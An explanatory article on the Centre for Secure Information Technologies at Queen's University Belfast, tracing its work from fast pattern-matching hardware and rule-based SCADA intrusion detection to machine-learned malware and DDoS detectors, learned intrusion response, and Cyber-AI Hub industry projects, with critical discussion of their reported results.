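# AI-enabled cyber defence and threats in the work of the Centre for Secure Information Technologies, Queen's University Belfast

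## What CSIT is and how its network security work led to machine learning

The Centre for Secure Information Technologies (CSIT) is the cyber security research centre of Queen's University Belfast, in Northern Ireland. Since 2009 its researchers have worked on ways to protect networks, industrial plant and personal devices from attack. They started with chips that search internet traffic at high speed, and went on to the computers that run power grids. Much of their later work uses machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from example data instead of taking them from a human expert. Queen's now runs a publicly funded programme of such work, the Cyber-AI Hub. *Evaluation of the Cyber AI Hub* (2026), a report for the UK's science and technology ministry (DSIT), gives the programme's dates as 2023 to 2027. The university is also a partner in the Laboratory for AI Security Research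 (LASR), a UK public-private body that began in November 2024.

### Founders, funders and member companies

In 2008 UK research funders chose an institute at Queen's to host one of seven Innovation and Knowledge Centres, according to the centre's entry with Security Delta, a Dutch security network. The scheme aims to turn young technologies into commercial products, so CSIT has employed engineers and business staff alongside its academics since it opened in 2009. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which pays for university research, funded it jointly with the Technology Strategy Board, now Innovate UK, which supports business innovation. The Engineer, a trade magazine, put the whole venture at £30 million. UKRI's *Building digital security systems to fight cybercrime* gives the core funding as £9 million from EPSRC, £5 million from Innovate UK and £10 million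 from Invest Northern Ireland, the region's development agency. Innovate UK reported that in March 2015 the two national funders announced £5 million for a second phase, to which Queen's added £9 million.

In 2012, EPSRC and GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, named Queen's among the first eight academic centres of excellence in cyber security research. They renewed the status in 2017.

The Russell Group, an association of research universities that includes Queen's, says in its profile *Queen's University Belfast* that companies joining CSIT as members get the use of up to £30 million of research and related services, favourable terms for exploiting intellectual property, and influence over what the centre studies. According to an account reproduced by the IT History Society, the members around 2015 included Allstate, BAE Systems, IBM, Intel and Thales, with 18 smaller firms as associates.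 GCHQ and other government bodies also helped to shape the research agenda. This arrangement favours working prototypes for particular customers over general results.

Most of the evidence about the centre's success comes from Queen's or its funders. *The Economic Impact of the Centre for Secure Information Technologies (CSIT)*, Queen's University Belfast's case study for the UK's 2021 assessment of university research, credits the centre with a leading part in creating about 1,600 cyber security jobs in Northern Ireland by 2019. That number covers the whole regional sector and comes from a government study that CSIT co-wrote. It is hard to say how many of those jobs would have come to Belfast anyway.

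### Four terms

An intrusion detection system is software or hardware that watches a network or computer for signs of attack and raises alerts. A simple one might warn an administrator when one office machine tries a thousand passwords on another.

Signature-based detection compares data with patterns from known attacks. If every copy of a worm contains the same string of bytes, the detector searches each packet (the small unit in which networks carry data) for that string. The method is dependable for known attacks but can't detect one that nobody has described yet.

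Anomaly detection instead uses a model of normal behaviour and flags departures from it. Suppose a pump controller usually receives one command a minute and suddenly receives fifty in a second. An anomaly detector can flag the burst without a signature. But if the cause is an engineer running a maintenance test, the alert is a false positive, meaning an alarm about harmless activity.

Threat intelligence is collected and analysed information about attackers, their methods and their tools. A bank might learn from it that a criminal group sends emails from certain addresses and then installs a certain program. The bank could then block those addresses and look for the program.

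### Fast hardware and Titan IC

Signature matching takes a lot of computation because a detector may hold thousands of patterns and, on a busy link, has very little time to compare a packet with all of them before the next one arrives. Sakir Sezer, who led this work at Queen's, told The Engineer at CSIT's launch that conventional processors handled data one character at a time and were far too slow to analyse internet traffic as it passed. His group was designing parallel processors that would take in up to 32 characters at once. CSIT was aiming for a prototype in about three years that would run at 100 to 10,000 times the speed of existing systems.

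Sezer's research had already led to a company, Titan IC, by then. According to the case study from Queen's University Belfast, the company came out of his work on fast lookup and pattern matching, and the same body of hardware research helped to win the funding for CSIT. *The deal signals the latest boost for Belfast’s thriving technology sector* (2020), an announcement from QUBIS, the university's commercial arm, describes Titan IC as a spin-out of QUBIS and CSIT, and in it CSIT's director, Máire O'Neill, also traces the company to the centre. The case study is more exact, since the announcement itself dates the company to 2007, two years before CSIT opened.

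Titan IC's main product was a processor for regular expressions, a notation for patterns with variable parts, such as "the word *login* followed by any ten digits". *A Survey on Regular Expression Matching for Deep Packet Inspection* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes pattern matching as a core step in checking the contents of packets for known signatures. Titan IC moved that step from the main processor to dedicated circuits. According to QUBIS's *Titan IC Systems Ltd*, these could scan for up to a million expressions in parallel on links of 100 gigabits per second. A company release, QUBIS's *Titan IC Breaks the 100G Barrier for Network Threat Detection at RSA* (March 2019), presented the processor as a way to speed up Snort, a widely used signature-based detector, from 10 to over 100 gigabits per second. These figures come from the seller. In March 2020, Mellanox, a maker of data-centre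 networking equipment that had worked with Titan IC for years, agreed to acquire the company.

None of this involved learning. The processor searched faster for patterns that people had written.

### From internet traffic to power grids

An industrial control system is the set of computers and networks that runs physical equipment. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) is the type that supervises equipment remotely, such as the circuit breakers in an electricity substation. Operators long thought these systems were safe because they weren't connected to public networks. Then in 2010 Stuxnet, a worm that interfered with industrial controllers, reached Iranian nuclear facilities. Many SCADA devices are old, with little computing power and no built-in security, and their owners often cannot update them, so the remaining option is to monitor the traffic between them.

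CSIT's researchers took up the problem in PRECYSE, a European project on protecting critical infrastructure that ran from March 2012 to February 2015. The Spanish company ETRA I+D coordinated it, and PRECYSE's *Publishable Summary* (2013) lists Queen's among the participants. *Periodic Report Summary 1*, on the EU's research project database CORDIS, sets out a year of specification, a year of building and a year of demonstrations in energy and transport. *The impact of the Centre for Secure Information Technologies (CSIT)* (2022), a Times Higher Education page that Queen's sponsored, reports that CSIT's work with another partner, the Austrian electricity distributor Linz AG, revealed several weaknesses in SCADA networks. Sezer also led CAPRICA, one of five projects in the 2014–2018 phase of a UK programme on industrial control security that Hankin outlines in *Some Research Topics* (2022).

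### The SCADA detector of 2014

The most fully documented product of this period is an intrusion detection system for substations. Yang, McLaughlin and colleagues (2014), including Sezer, submitted *Multiattribute SCADA-Specific Intrusion Detection System for Power Networks* in November 2012, eight months into PRECYSE, and it appeared in February 2014. The design relies on SCADA networks being predictable. A substation has a fixed set of devices, which use a few protocols (agreed formats for messages) to exchange a small number of packets in regular patterns. This makes it nearly feasible to write down everything that is normal on a substation's network, whereas an office network changes too often for that.

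The detector first checks each packet against access-control white lists, which hold the permitted hardware addresses, network addresses and ports (the numbers that identify services on a machine) for both sender and receiver. It raises an alert for anything not on the lists. It also stores which hardware address belongs to which network address, because two machines using the same network address suggest that one is impersonating the other. It then checks the packet against a protocol white list. For example, it might permit only one SCADA protocol between two control centres and report everything else.

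The last stage looks inside the packet, at what the message would mean for the physical equipment. It consists of six behaviour rules:

| Detector | When it raises an alert | What people set beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | A breaker reads "open" while current still flows, or "closed" while almost none does | The current that counts as near zero |
| Relay protection | An overload alarm arrives but no measured current exceeds the overload setting, or a trip signal arrives but the currents are not near zero | The overload setting of the device |
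| Time-related | The same critical command comes again too soon or too often | The shortest interval and the highest frequency |
| Length | The length that the packet states differs from its real length | Only the position of the length field |
| Range | Current, voltage, power or frequency lies outside its operating limits | The limits and a tolerance |
| Function code | The packet carries an instruction code outside the permitted set | The permitted codes |

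The correlation, relay and time-related rules need more than one packet, so the system keeps a database of the latest state of breakers and relays. It updates the database only with packets that have passed both white lists.

This is anomaly detection as defined above, since the system describes normal operation and reports departures from it. But engineers wrote the whole description when they installed the system, listing the trusted devices, choosing the protocol and setting the thresholds. Yang and colleagues warn that installers must understand the protocols, the field devices and the site, or the system will raise false alarms and miss attacks.

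Other researchers had already tried neural networks and other statistical models on SCADA traffic, but Yang and colleagues judged these methods too inaccurate to use alone because they raised false alarms and missed real attacks. So in 2014, one of CSIT's main network defence groups was arguing for hand-written rules over learned models.

For the test, the researchers built a small copy of a real solar power installation's control network. Four computers acted as the operator's screen, the gateway to the field devices, a field device and the attacker. The attacking computer exploited ARP, the protocol that machines on a local network use to find each other's hardware addresses. Because ARP cannot verify replies, the attacking computer could send false ones to the screen and the gateway, place itself between them, and read and alter what they sent. The detector received a copy of the traffic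 from the network switch.

The team captured 500 packets, 50 of them malicious. Twelve of these violated the access lists, seven violated the protocol list and 31 violated the behaviour rules. The detector found all 50 and raised no false alarms.

That result is weaker than it looks, because every malicious packet broke a rule the system was built to enforce, and a correct program will always detect such packets. Yang and colleagues nearly concede this when they write that a deterministic method will detect every malicious packet in any given experiment. An attack that follows the rules would be harder to detect. If an intruder took over the operator's computer and sent a single command to open a breaker, the addresses, protocol and code would all be valid, and the current would fall to zero as the correlation rule requires. The 450 harmless packets were also too few to show much about false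 alarms over months of operation. The team recommended further trials on exact replicas of live systems and complained that the field had no open dataset for comparing detectors.

The evidence on speed is better. In 60 runs the processing took 46.5 microseconds on average and 59 at most. To estimate the worst case, the team fitted a Gumbel distribution, a standard curve for extreme values:

F(x) = exp(−exp(−(x − 35.34)/19.34))

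Here F(x) is the probability that the processing time is at most x microseconds. The team considered only times above the 59 microseconds already observed, and found with 99% confidence that the maximum would not exceed 151 microseconds. The fastest protection messages in a substation must arrive within 5 milliseconds, a limit more than thirty times as long.

### SPARKS, ADAMA and the first learned models

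According to its record for the 2021 research assessment, *Multiattribute SCADA-specific intrusion detection system for power networks* (2014) led to CSIT's second-phase grant and to SPARKS, a European project on smart grids, which are electricity networks that rely on constant digital monitoring and control. SPARKS came out of a 2013 EU funding call and was coordinated by the Austrian Institute of Technology. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, the project built a new multi-attribute detector on Suricata, an open-source successor to Snort, whereas the 2014 version had run on CSIT's own traffic-analysis platform, ITACA. The new detector looked for suspicious settings, commands, measurements and replies among solar inverters, which convert solar panels' output for the grid. In a laboratory demonstration, the partners connected attack detection to control software that could limit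 physical damage.

SPARKS also produced a separate tool that used machine learning. It trained models of normal behaviour on sensor data from a microgrid (a small local power network) in Cork, Ireland, and combined them with expert knowledge. The credit belongs to a consortium that included the data-storage company EMC and several other universities and firms, not to CSIT alone. Still, CSIT was by then working in a project that used both learned models and hand-written rules. *Multidimensional Intrusion Detection System for IEC 61850-Based SCADA Networks*, a later paper by Yang, Xu and colleagues, again including McLaughlin and Sezer, describes a detector that still used rules based on physical knowledge and protocol specifications.

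ADAMA (Analysing and Detecting Advanced Multi-stage Attacks), an EPSRC project that ran from 2016 to 2018, addressed a different weakness. A serious attack on a factory may take weeks and involve many steps, each of which sets off a minor alert or none. *Addressing multi-stage attacks using expert knowledge and contextual information* (Aparicio-Navarro, Chadza and colleagues, 2019) points out that the detectors of the time looked for individual attacks. ADAMA's researchers planned to use threat intelligence by analysing reported attacks on industrial systems and deriving measures of how far an intruder had got. The operator would then see the state of the whole threat instead of a list of separate alerts. The project description on Cyberwatching.eu presents this as a hypothesis to test on a realistic factory network.

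### What carried over

Some of the researchers stayed throughout. Kieran McLaughlin completed his doctorate in 2006 on fast lookup hardware for networks, as CSaP's *Dr Kieran McLaughlin* records, and then moved to SCADA security. Maynard, a doctoral student at CSIT from 2013, worked on PRECYSE and later on ADAMA. Sezer is credited on the pattern-matching research, the grid detectors and CSIT's later papers on Android malware.

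Network defence still relied largely on captured packets and the fields inside them, and time and computing power were still limited. ITACA could analyse up to 4 gigabits per second, and any more elaborate detector had to keep up with the traffic on its own link. Similar limits applied to LUCID, a neural network for detecting floods of hostile traffic, which its designers kept small enough to run on modest hardware.

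Machine learning changed where descriptions of attacks and of normal behaviour came from. In 2014 an engineer had to know that a certain current was too high or a certain command too frequent. A learned model derives such boundaries from examples, and can do so even for phone apps or open internet traffic, where no one could write a complete white list. However, it needs many examples, usually with labels marking the attacks, and Yang and colleagues had found such data missing for SCADA.

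There is little sign that anyone planned the move to machine learning from the start. Queen's University Belfast lists the centre's four research areas as connected services, networked systems, industrial control and security intelligence. The March 2015 funding announcement includes algorithms for detecting anomalies in complex networks among past successes and names malware on phones and laptops as a target, but it does not mention machine learning or AI.

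## Machine learning for detecting malware and network attacks

CSIT's researchers had labelled examples for Android apps, but not for SCADA. New apps appear too fast for people to inspect, and malware (software written to do harm) can evade a signature scanner after a small change to its code.

### Android apps as sequences of instructions

An Android app contains bytecode, a long list of simple instructions for the phone. Each instruction consists of an opcode, which specifies the operation, and operands, which specify what it acts on. For example, the opcode *invoke-virtual* calls a piece of code, and its operands identify which piece.

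In 2015, Yerima, Sezer and a colleague trained an Android malware detector on 179 features, such as the permissions an app requests and the system functions it calls. The program learned how to weigh these features, but experts had to choose them. Kang, Yerima, Sezer and McLaughlin (2016), in *N-gram Opcode Analysis for Android Malware Detection*, used opcodes from the app's code so that the program could find its own features.

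Their system first disassembles the app, which turns its bytecode into readable instructions, and discards the operands. It then slides a window of n opcodes along each method (a self-contained block of code) and records every sequence. A method with seven instructions yields six sequences of length two and five of length three. The system then lists all the sequences in the app, with either the number of times each occurs or a 1 or 0 for present or absent.

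These lists grow very long. In a collection of 2,520 apps the team found 214 distinct opcodes, 399,598 distinct sequences of three and more than 37 million of ten. To cut them down, the researchers scored each sequence by information gain, which measures how much the sequence reduces uncertainty about whether an app is malicious:

IG(X|Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

Here X is the app's class and Y is the sequence's entry in the list. Half of the apps were malicious, so H(X) was 1 bit. If a sequence occurs in three quarters of the malicious apps and one quarter of the harmless ones, the remaining uncertainty is 0.81 bits and the gain is 0.19. The team kept every sequence with a gain above 0.1, which left 12,802 sequences of length three in the present-or-absent version.

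The 1,260 malicious apps came from the Android Malware Genome Project and belonged to 49 families. The 1,260 harmless ones came from Google Play, and the team had checked them with VirusTotal, a service that runs many virus scanners on a file. The researchers trained four standard classifiers on nine tenths of the apps and tested them on the remaining tenth, repeating this until every tenth had served as the test. They scored the results by F-measure, which combines precision (the share of alerts that are correct) with recall (the share of malware found). The best score, 98%, came from using sequences of three opcodes with a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap. Recording only whether a sequence was present worked slightly better than counting how often it appeared, although counts of single opcodes did well enough for the team to suggest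 them for lightweight use. The method also sorted malware into its families with an F-measure of 98%.

Kang and colleagues report a single selection of sequences for the whole collection. If they made it before separating out the test apps, those apps helped to choose the features and this score is probably a little high. Most of the hundred most informative sequences of length five occurred mainly in harmless apps, so the classifier was largely recognising what Google Play apps look like. What it learned about malware also depended heavily on which harmless apps it was given. Jerome and colleagues had earlier used the same malware with different harmless apps, and none of their ten best sequences appeared among the CSIT team's ten best. Six of Jerome's ten survived the CSIT team's selection, but the highest ranked 11,770th.

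### A neural network on the raw sequence

McLaughlin and colleagues also removed the counting and the selection. *Graph Neural Network-based Android Malware Classification with Jumping Knowledge* (2022) describes their system as a convolutional neural network that takes an app's opcodes in their original order. The system encodes each opcode as a one-hot vector, a row of zeros with a single 1 whose position identifies the opcode. An embedding layer turns that row into a short list of numbers, which training adjusts to suit the task.

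A convolutional network contains filters, small grids of learned weights that slide along the input and produce a high number wherever it resembles their pattern. On opcodes, a filter works rather like one of the short sequences above, but it can also respond to near matches, which a table of sequences would treat as different entries. Training adjusts the filters and the final classifier together, so researchers don't have to score millions of candidate sequences first.

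The network still took only opcodes as input. *Droidetec* (2020), which presents a rival detector, objects that the system covered just 218 of them, most of which have little to do with behaviour. An instruction that makes the phone wait and one that reads the name of the SIM card's operator both call a function, so they look the same once the operands are removed. The objection applies equally to the 2016 method. It is a strong objection because which function an app calls often matters more than the fact that it calls one.

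### The re-test on newer apps

By the 2020s the Genome Project's samples were old and Android had grown, so Muzaffar, Ragab Hassen and colleagues rebuilt 18 published detectors for *Investigating Feature and Model Importance in Android Malware Detection* (2023) and ran them on 62,000 harmless and 62,000 malicious apps. They had collected the harmless apps from 2019 to 2021, and much of the malware came from a 2020 collection.

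One of the 18 is CSIT's opcode method. The re-test cites *N-opcode Analysis for Android Malware Classification and Categorization* (Kang, Yerima and colleagues, 2016), a conference paper by the same four researchers as the journal version, with the same 2,520 apps and 98% score. The numbers of distinct sequences that Muzaffar and colleagues list for it also match those in the journal version.

The method still performed well. The best version used the presence or absence of sequences of five opcodes and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It reached 97.3% accuracy, detected 96.5% of the malware and wrongly flagged 2.1% of the harmless apps. On these newer apps, it was among the five best detectors that examine an app's code without running it. Several other published detectors did much worse than their original papers had reported.

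This result is stronger evidence for the features than for any particular trained program. Muzaffar and colleagues trained every model from scratch on the newer apps, so their test didn't measure how well a detector trained in 2016 would have detected malware from 2020. A phone company that installed such a detector and never retrained it would be relying on it to catch newer malware.

The re-test included two convolutional networks that worked on opcodes, though not McLaughlin's. One processed the opcodes as a sequence and reached 93.6% accuracy, and the other converted them into colour images and reached 91.3%. Both were less accurate than the random forest. Learning from the raw sequence saves human work, but on this evidence it doesn't improve detection.

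### LUCID and floods of traffic

CSIT's best-documented machine-learning detector for networks is LUCID, which Doriguzzi-Corin, Millar and colleagues (2020) built at CSIT and Fondazione Bruno Kessler, an Italian research institute. It detects distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines flood a service with traffic until it stops working. Attackers often use hijacked cameras and other household devices for this, so a detector close to those devices could stop the traffic as it leaves them. In his doctoral thesis, *Methods and Techniques for Dynamic Deployability of Software-Defined Security Services*, Doriguzzi-Corin (2020) explains why this is difficult for a telecom operator. The equipment at the edge of the network is small and shared, and a signature-based system with a large database can slow down everything else that runs on it.

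LUCID works on flows, each consisting of the two-way traffic that shares one pair of addresses, one pair of ports and one protocol. Many earlier detectors used statistics about a whole flow, such as its total length, but a live system has to decide before the flow ends. LUCID therefore divides time into windows and treats the part of a flow in each window as a separate sample.

It takes 11 features from each packet: the time since the sample's first packet, the packet's length, the highest protocol layer in it, the list of protocols, the IP flags, four values from the TCP header (length, acknowledgement number, flags and window size), the UDP length and the ICMP type. TCP, UDP and ICMP are three of the internet's basic protocols. The designers left out addresses and ports because a model trained on them could learn to recognise the particular machine that was the attacker in the training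 data, which would be of no use anywhere else.

The packets become the rows of a table with 11 columns, and every table must have the same number of rows. If LUCID keeps at most 10 packets per flow, a flow with 4 packets in the window fills four rows, and LUCID fills the other six with zeros. A flow with 14 packets loses the last four. LUCID also rescales every value to between 0 and 1.

The table then goes through the following layers:

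1. In the convolutional layer, 64 filters, each three packets high and 11 features wide, slide down the table one row at a time. With 10 rows, each filter fits in eight positions and produces eight numbers. The layer replaces negative numbers with zero.
2. The pooling layer keeps only the largest values from each filter. In the final design this is a single value per filter, so LUCID registers that a pattern occurred but not where.
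3. The classification layer combines the 64 values into one number x and converts it into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Above 0.5, LUCID labels the sample as an attack.

The final version kept up to 100 packets from 100-second windows. It had 2,241 adjustable parameters, very few for a neural network: 33 weights and one offset for each of the 64 filters, and 65 parameters in the last layer.

### LUCID's scores

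The team trained and tested LUCID on three public datasets from the University of New Brunswick in Canada, whose researchers had used software to generate both normal traffic and attacks. The team used equal numbers of harmless and malicious flows and set aside a tenth of them for testing.

| Test data | Source of the attack | Accuracy | Attacks found | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
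| ISCX2012 | A network of hijacked machines | 98.88% | 99.52% | 1.79% |
| CIC2017 | The flooding tool LOIC | 99.67% | 99.94% | 0.59% |
| CSECIC2018 | Its successor, HOIC | 99.87% | 99.89% | 0.16% |
| All three | Mixed | 99.46% | 99.79% | 0.87% |

For comparison, the team rebuilt the strongest version of DeepDefense, an earlier detector with about a million weights. LUCID and the rebuilt DeepDefense were almost equally accurate, but on the same server LUCID classified more than 55,000 samples a second and DeepDefense about 1,300. The reported 40-fold cut in processing time is based on these figures. The comparison between the two networks is fair, although DeepDefense's own designers might have produced a faster version.

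LUCID also ran on an NVIDIA Jetson TX2, a small development board with 8 gigabytes of memory. It handled about 23,000 samples a second using the board's graphics processor, and the team could retrain it there in 75 minutes, or about two hours without that processor. Memory was a tighter limit than speed, because a 100-second window at full speed would need about 20 gigabytes. Cutting the window to 10 seconds and the packet limit to 10 reduced the memory needed a hundredfold and lowered the F-measure only from 0.9946 to 0.9928. However, the board read stored data from a disk, and the team did not measure how long it would take to capture live packets and sort them into flows, so the speed on a real link is unknown.

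A more serious limit is that the accuracy figures in the table above do not show how LUCID would handle a kind of attack outside its three training datasets. When Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues trained an early version on the 2012 data alone and tested it on the 2017 data, it missed about 17% of the attacks. They responded by training on a mixture of all three datasets, which raised the scores, but the test flows then came from the same recordings as the training flows.

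The team also examined which features activated the filters most. The highest protocol layer came first and the IP flags second. In these datasets 99.99% of attack packets carried the flag "don't fragment", against about 92% of harmless packets. Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues take this as a sign that LUCID had learned something relevant about attacks. It might equally be a habit of the few tools that generated the traffic, and an attacker with another tool could set the flag differently. (Deliberate evasion of detectors is a subject of its own, treated later with other attacks on AI.)

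Some attacks also cannot be detected from a single flow. In 2018 Hagan, Kang, McLaughlin and Sezer published a detector for ZeuS, malware whose infected machines communicate with many others at once. According to their abstract in the online bibliography CPS-VO, no single connection reveals such a network, so their system linked connections over a longer period. It ran in real time and used hand-written rules, which CSIT never entirely replaced with machine learning.

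### False alerts when attacks are rare

All of these tests used equal numbers of harmless and malicious examples. Real traffic is rarely so balanced, which affects how the scores should be interpreted.

Take 1,000,000 flows, of which 100 are malicious, and a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless flows. It catches 99 attacks. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 flows, which makes 9,999 false positives. An analyst who opens an alert has a chance of 99 in 10,098, or just under 1%, of finding an attack. In general, if p is the share of flows that are malicious, r the share of attacks found and f the false positive rate, then:

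P(attack | alert) = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

If p were one half, 99% of the same detector's alerts would be correct, solely because the traffic had changed. For half of the alerts to be genuine in the first case, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000.

LUCID's combined scores lead to almost the same result. With 100 attacks in a million flows, it would raise about 100 true alerts and 8,700 false ones. False alerts are less of a problem for DDoS detection than for most tasks, because malicious flows are common during a flood, and in the 2018 recording they outnumbered the harmless ones. An operator could also ignore scattered alerts and react only when their number jumps, but this would miss a single intruder who quietly copies files.

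The Android detectors can also raise far more false alarms than correct ones when malware is rare. Suppose a store receives 100,000 new apps, 100 of them malicious. The best opcode model in the re-test would catch about 96 of the malicious apps and wrongly flag about 2,100 harmless ones. Muzaffar and colleagues argue that missing malware is worse than raising a false alarm. That is true for one app on one phone, but less clearly true for a store whose staff must check every flagged app by hand. Some of CSIT's later projects with companies deal with this workload by sorting alerts for analysts.

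### From alerts to responses

An intrusion response system automatically chooses a response to a genuine alert, such as blocking an address, restarting a program or disconnecting a machine from the network.

The calculation above also shows why responding to alerts is harder to automate than detection. If 99 of 10,098 alerts are genuine, a system that isolates a machine after every alert will isolate 101 machines needlessly for each one under attack. That makes sense only if an unanswered attack does more than 101 times as much harm as a needless isolation. This may be true for a bank's payment system, but is unlikely to be for an ordinary office computer.

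In a 2020 paper, Hughes, McLaughlin and Sezer proposed a standard format for countermeasures, so that one organisation could describe a response that worked and another organisation's system could carry it out. According to the paper's abstract on CPS-VO, existing systems had no suitable response to a new attack and sometimes overreacted by blocking whole ports or restarting services. The researchers tested the idea on an emulated network, in which an insider tried to take over a mail server by sending it more data than its memory buffer could hold. A system that could take in new countermeasures stopped attacks that succeeded against a system with a fixed list. The test covered one scenario and assumed that somebody had already worked out the right response.

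*Towards Intrusion Response Intel* (2021), by the same three researchers, extends the idea to a counterpart of threat intelligence, in which organisations would exchange information about how to respond to attacks. The researchers compared existing threat intelligence sources and response systems, used them to set requirements, and proposed a template based on models from MITRE, a US non-profit whose catalogues of attack methods are widely used. The paper reports no measured results for this design. The harder question seems to be whether organisations would trust a stranger's instructions enough to run them automatically on their own servers.

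A shared library still needs a system to choose from it. Researchers had mostly proposed model-based systems, which rely on an explicit description of the network and of how attacks proceed. In *A Model-Free Approach to Intrusion Response Systems*, Hughes, McLaughlin and Sezer (2022) tried to do without such a description. In machine learning, "model-free" usually describes a program that learns which actions work by observing their results, without a description of how its surroundings will react.

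Reinforcement learning is the main way to train such a program, which researchers call an agent. At each step the agent receives the state of the network, such as the current alerts and the machines still running. It then picks an action and receives a reward, which is a number set by its designers. They might give +10 for stopping an intruder, −1 for each minute that a service is down and −50 for stolen data. Over many simulated attacks the agent learns to choose actions that lead to a high total. The reward therefore reflects the designers' judgement of how serious each outcome is. If the penalty for downtime is too small, the agent will learn to switch off everything at the first sign of trouble.

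Researchers elsewhere have since tested such agents in more realistic settings. *Reinforcement learning in action* (2026) reports on agents that defended an emulated industrial-style network against long, multi-stage attacks of the kind CSIT's ADAMA project had studied. It compares two common training methods, deep Q-networks, which estimate the value of each possible action, and proximal policy optimisation, which makes small adjustments to how the agent chooses actions. Agents trained with either method learned effective, well-timed defences under realistic time limits. However, they were trained and tested in the same emulated environment, much as LUCID was trained and tested on the same three datasets.

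*Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* addresses the problem of moving an agent to another network. An ordinary agent is built for a fixed number of machines and a fixed list of actions, so it becomes useless when the network grows. This agent uses a graph neural network, which represents machines as points and their connections as lines, to condense a network of any size into a description of fixed length. It then chooses from the same short list of actions on every network. It is tested in CAGE Challenge 4, a simulation in which several agents defend parts of a network that differ in size and layout. The simulation includes realistic events from intrusion detection systems.

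The proportion of false alerts in training strongly affects what an agent learns. If most of the alerts are genuine, the agent earns a high reward by acting on every one. On a network where 99 alerts in 100 are false, an agent that did this would spend nearly all its time disrupting harmless machines.

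## The Cyber-AI Hub's projects on threat intelligence, anomalies and alert triage

Since 2023, much of CSIT's work on problems like this flood of false alerts has taken place in the Cyber-AI Hub, where its engineers and academics work with security companies. The companies choose the problems and decide how much of the results to publish.

### Four strands and two totals

CSIT and companies run joint projects in the Technologies Hub strand. According to DSIT, the strand was to complete eight projects and produce five useful technologies, processes or minimum viable products (first versions complete enough for people to use and test). The doctoral programme pays 15 PhD students £27,000 a year each, and a bursary scheme supports 40 master's students in AI or applied cyber security. The last strand is the Snapshot, a yearly survey of Northern Ireland's cyber security industry. The whole programme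 should add 150 jobs towards a government target of 5,000 in the region by 2030.

UKRI's *Northern Ireland cybersecurity centre gets UK government backing*, issued ahead of a Belfast conference in April 2023, announced £18.9 million in funding, but DSIT's later figures add up to £14.9 million.

| Source of money | Announced in 2023 | DSIT's figures for the programme |
|---|---|---|
| New Deal for Northern Ireland, a UK government package | £11.0 million | £10.4 million |
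| Partners | £4.6 million | £4.5 million |
| EPSRC | £3.3 million | Not included |
| Total | £18.9 million | £14.9 million |

The EPSRC grant accounts for most of the gap, because it paid for CSIT's continuing research and not for the Hub programme. The New Deal share also fell by £0.6 million, and neither UKRI nor DSIT explains why. *Evaluation of the Cyber AI Hub programme* (2025), which DSIT commissioned from Steer Economic Development, credited the whole £4.5 million to commercial partners. DSIT's newer breakdown is £2.2 million from industry and £2.3 million from Queen's, so companies are paying for about 15% of the programme.

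Each project has two supervising academics, a lead engineer, a postdoctoral researcher and a reviewer, who plan their work in blocks of two or three weeks. Contracts came seven to eight months late because Queen's found that several of its partners might exceed the limit on public money that a firm can receive under subsidy rules. A new UK–EU agreement on Northern Ireland had just changed the legal background, and few local lawyers knew the subject. Some companies began work without a contract, and one told Steer Economic Development that it had lost key staff because of the uncertainty.

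### Pytilia and the ranking of vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can exploit. The main public list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, has over 290,000 entries, and no company can deal at once with all those that affect it. Pytilia, a Belfast firm of about 50 people, is building an engine with CSIT to work out which vulnerabilities a particular business should fix first.

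The engine starts with an inventory of the firm's software, including version numbers and how much the business depends on each system. It then collects data on known vulnerabilities from outside sources, along with threat intelligence on how attackers operate and whether they already have a working exploit for each flaw. It discards flaws that don't apply to the firm's versions and gives each remaining flaw a risk score based on how important the affected system is and how easy the flaw is to exploit. Staff can read the results on a dashboard or ask about them in ordinary language.

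DSIT does not give the formula, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a retailer rates its systems from 1 (hardly matters) to 5 (the business stops without it), and the engine multiplies this rating by the estimated chance that someone will exploit the flaw.

| Where the flaw is | General severity out of 10 | Importance to the retailer | Chance of exploitation | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
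| A mail program the retailer doesn't use | 9.8 | None | None | 0 |
| The database on a test machine | 9.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The payroll system | 7.5 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The online shop | 6.5 | 5 | 0.9 | 4.5 |

This order is the exact reverse of the ranking by general severity. The flaw in the online shop is the least severe of the four, but criminals are already using it against a system the retailer can't do without.

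A score like this depends on the accuracy of the inventory, so flaws on an unlisted server receive no score. The score also treats each machine separately, although an intruder may break into a neglected test machine because it connects to the payroll system.

By autumn 2025 the team had designed the system and brought the vulnerability data together. It was still working on the models, scanning and monitoring, with completion due in March 2026. The most ambitious part is to group known vulnerabilities and use them to predict which new ones a firm is likely to face. Queen's academics think this work might lead to a publication, but DSIT reports no results from it.

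The project began in November 2023 but the contract followed only in August 2024, so for nine months the two sides had trouble sharing code. The clearest gain so far is in skills. Pytilia's engineers learned to build retrieval-augmented generation systems, in which a language model answers from documents fetched by a search, and they can use this skill in other work. Queen's has added a short module on the subject to its AI master's course.

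### Skurio's ransomware classifier

Skurio's project dealt with threat intelligence from openly available sources. Its best-documented product is a classifier for ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them. Knowing which kind of ransomware was used helps a defender guess who is responsible, what they usually do next and whether a free unlocking tool exists.

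The classifier uses a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text. This training already covers some technical language, so the model may need fewer labelled examples than a classifier trained from scratch. That matters for new kinds of ransomware because few samples are available at first.

The project aimed to classify malware with up to 96% accuracy, but DSIT gives no measured result. Even a measured 96% would mean little without a breakdown of how many samples came from each malware family. If 90 of 100 samples belonged to one family, a program that always named that family would be 90% accurate.

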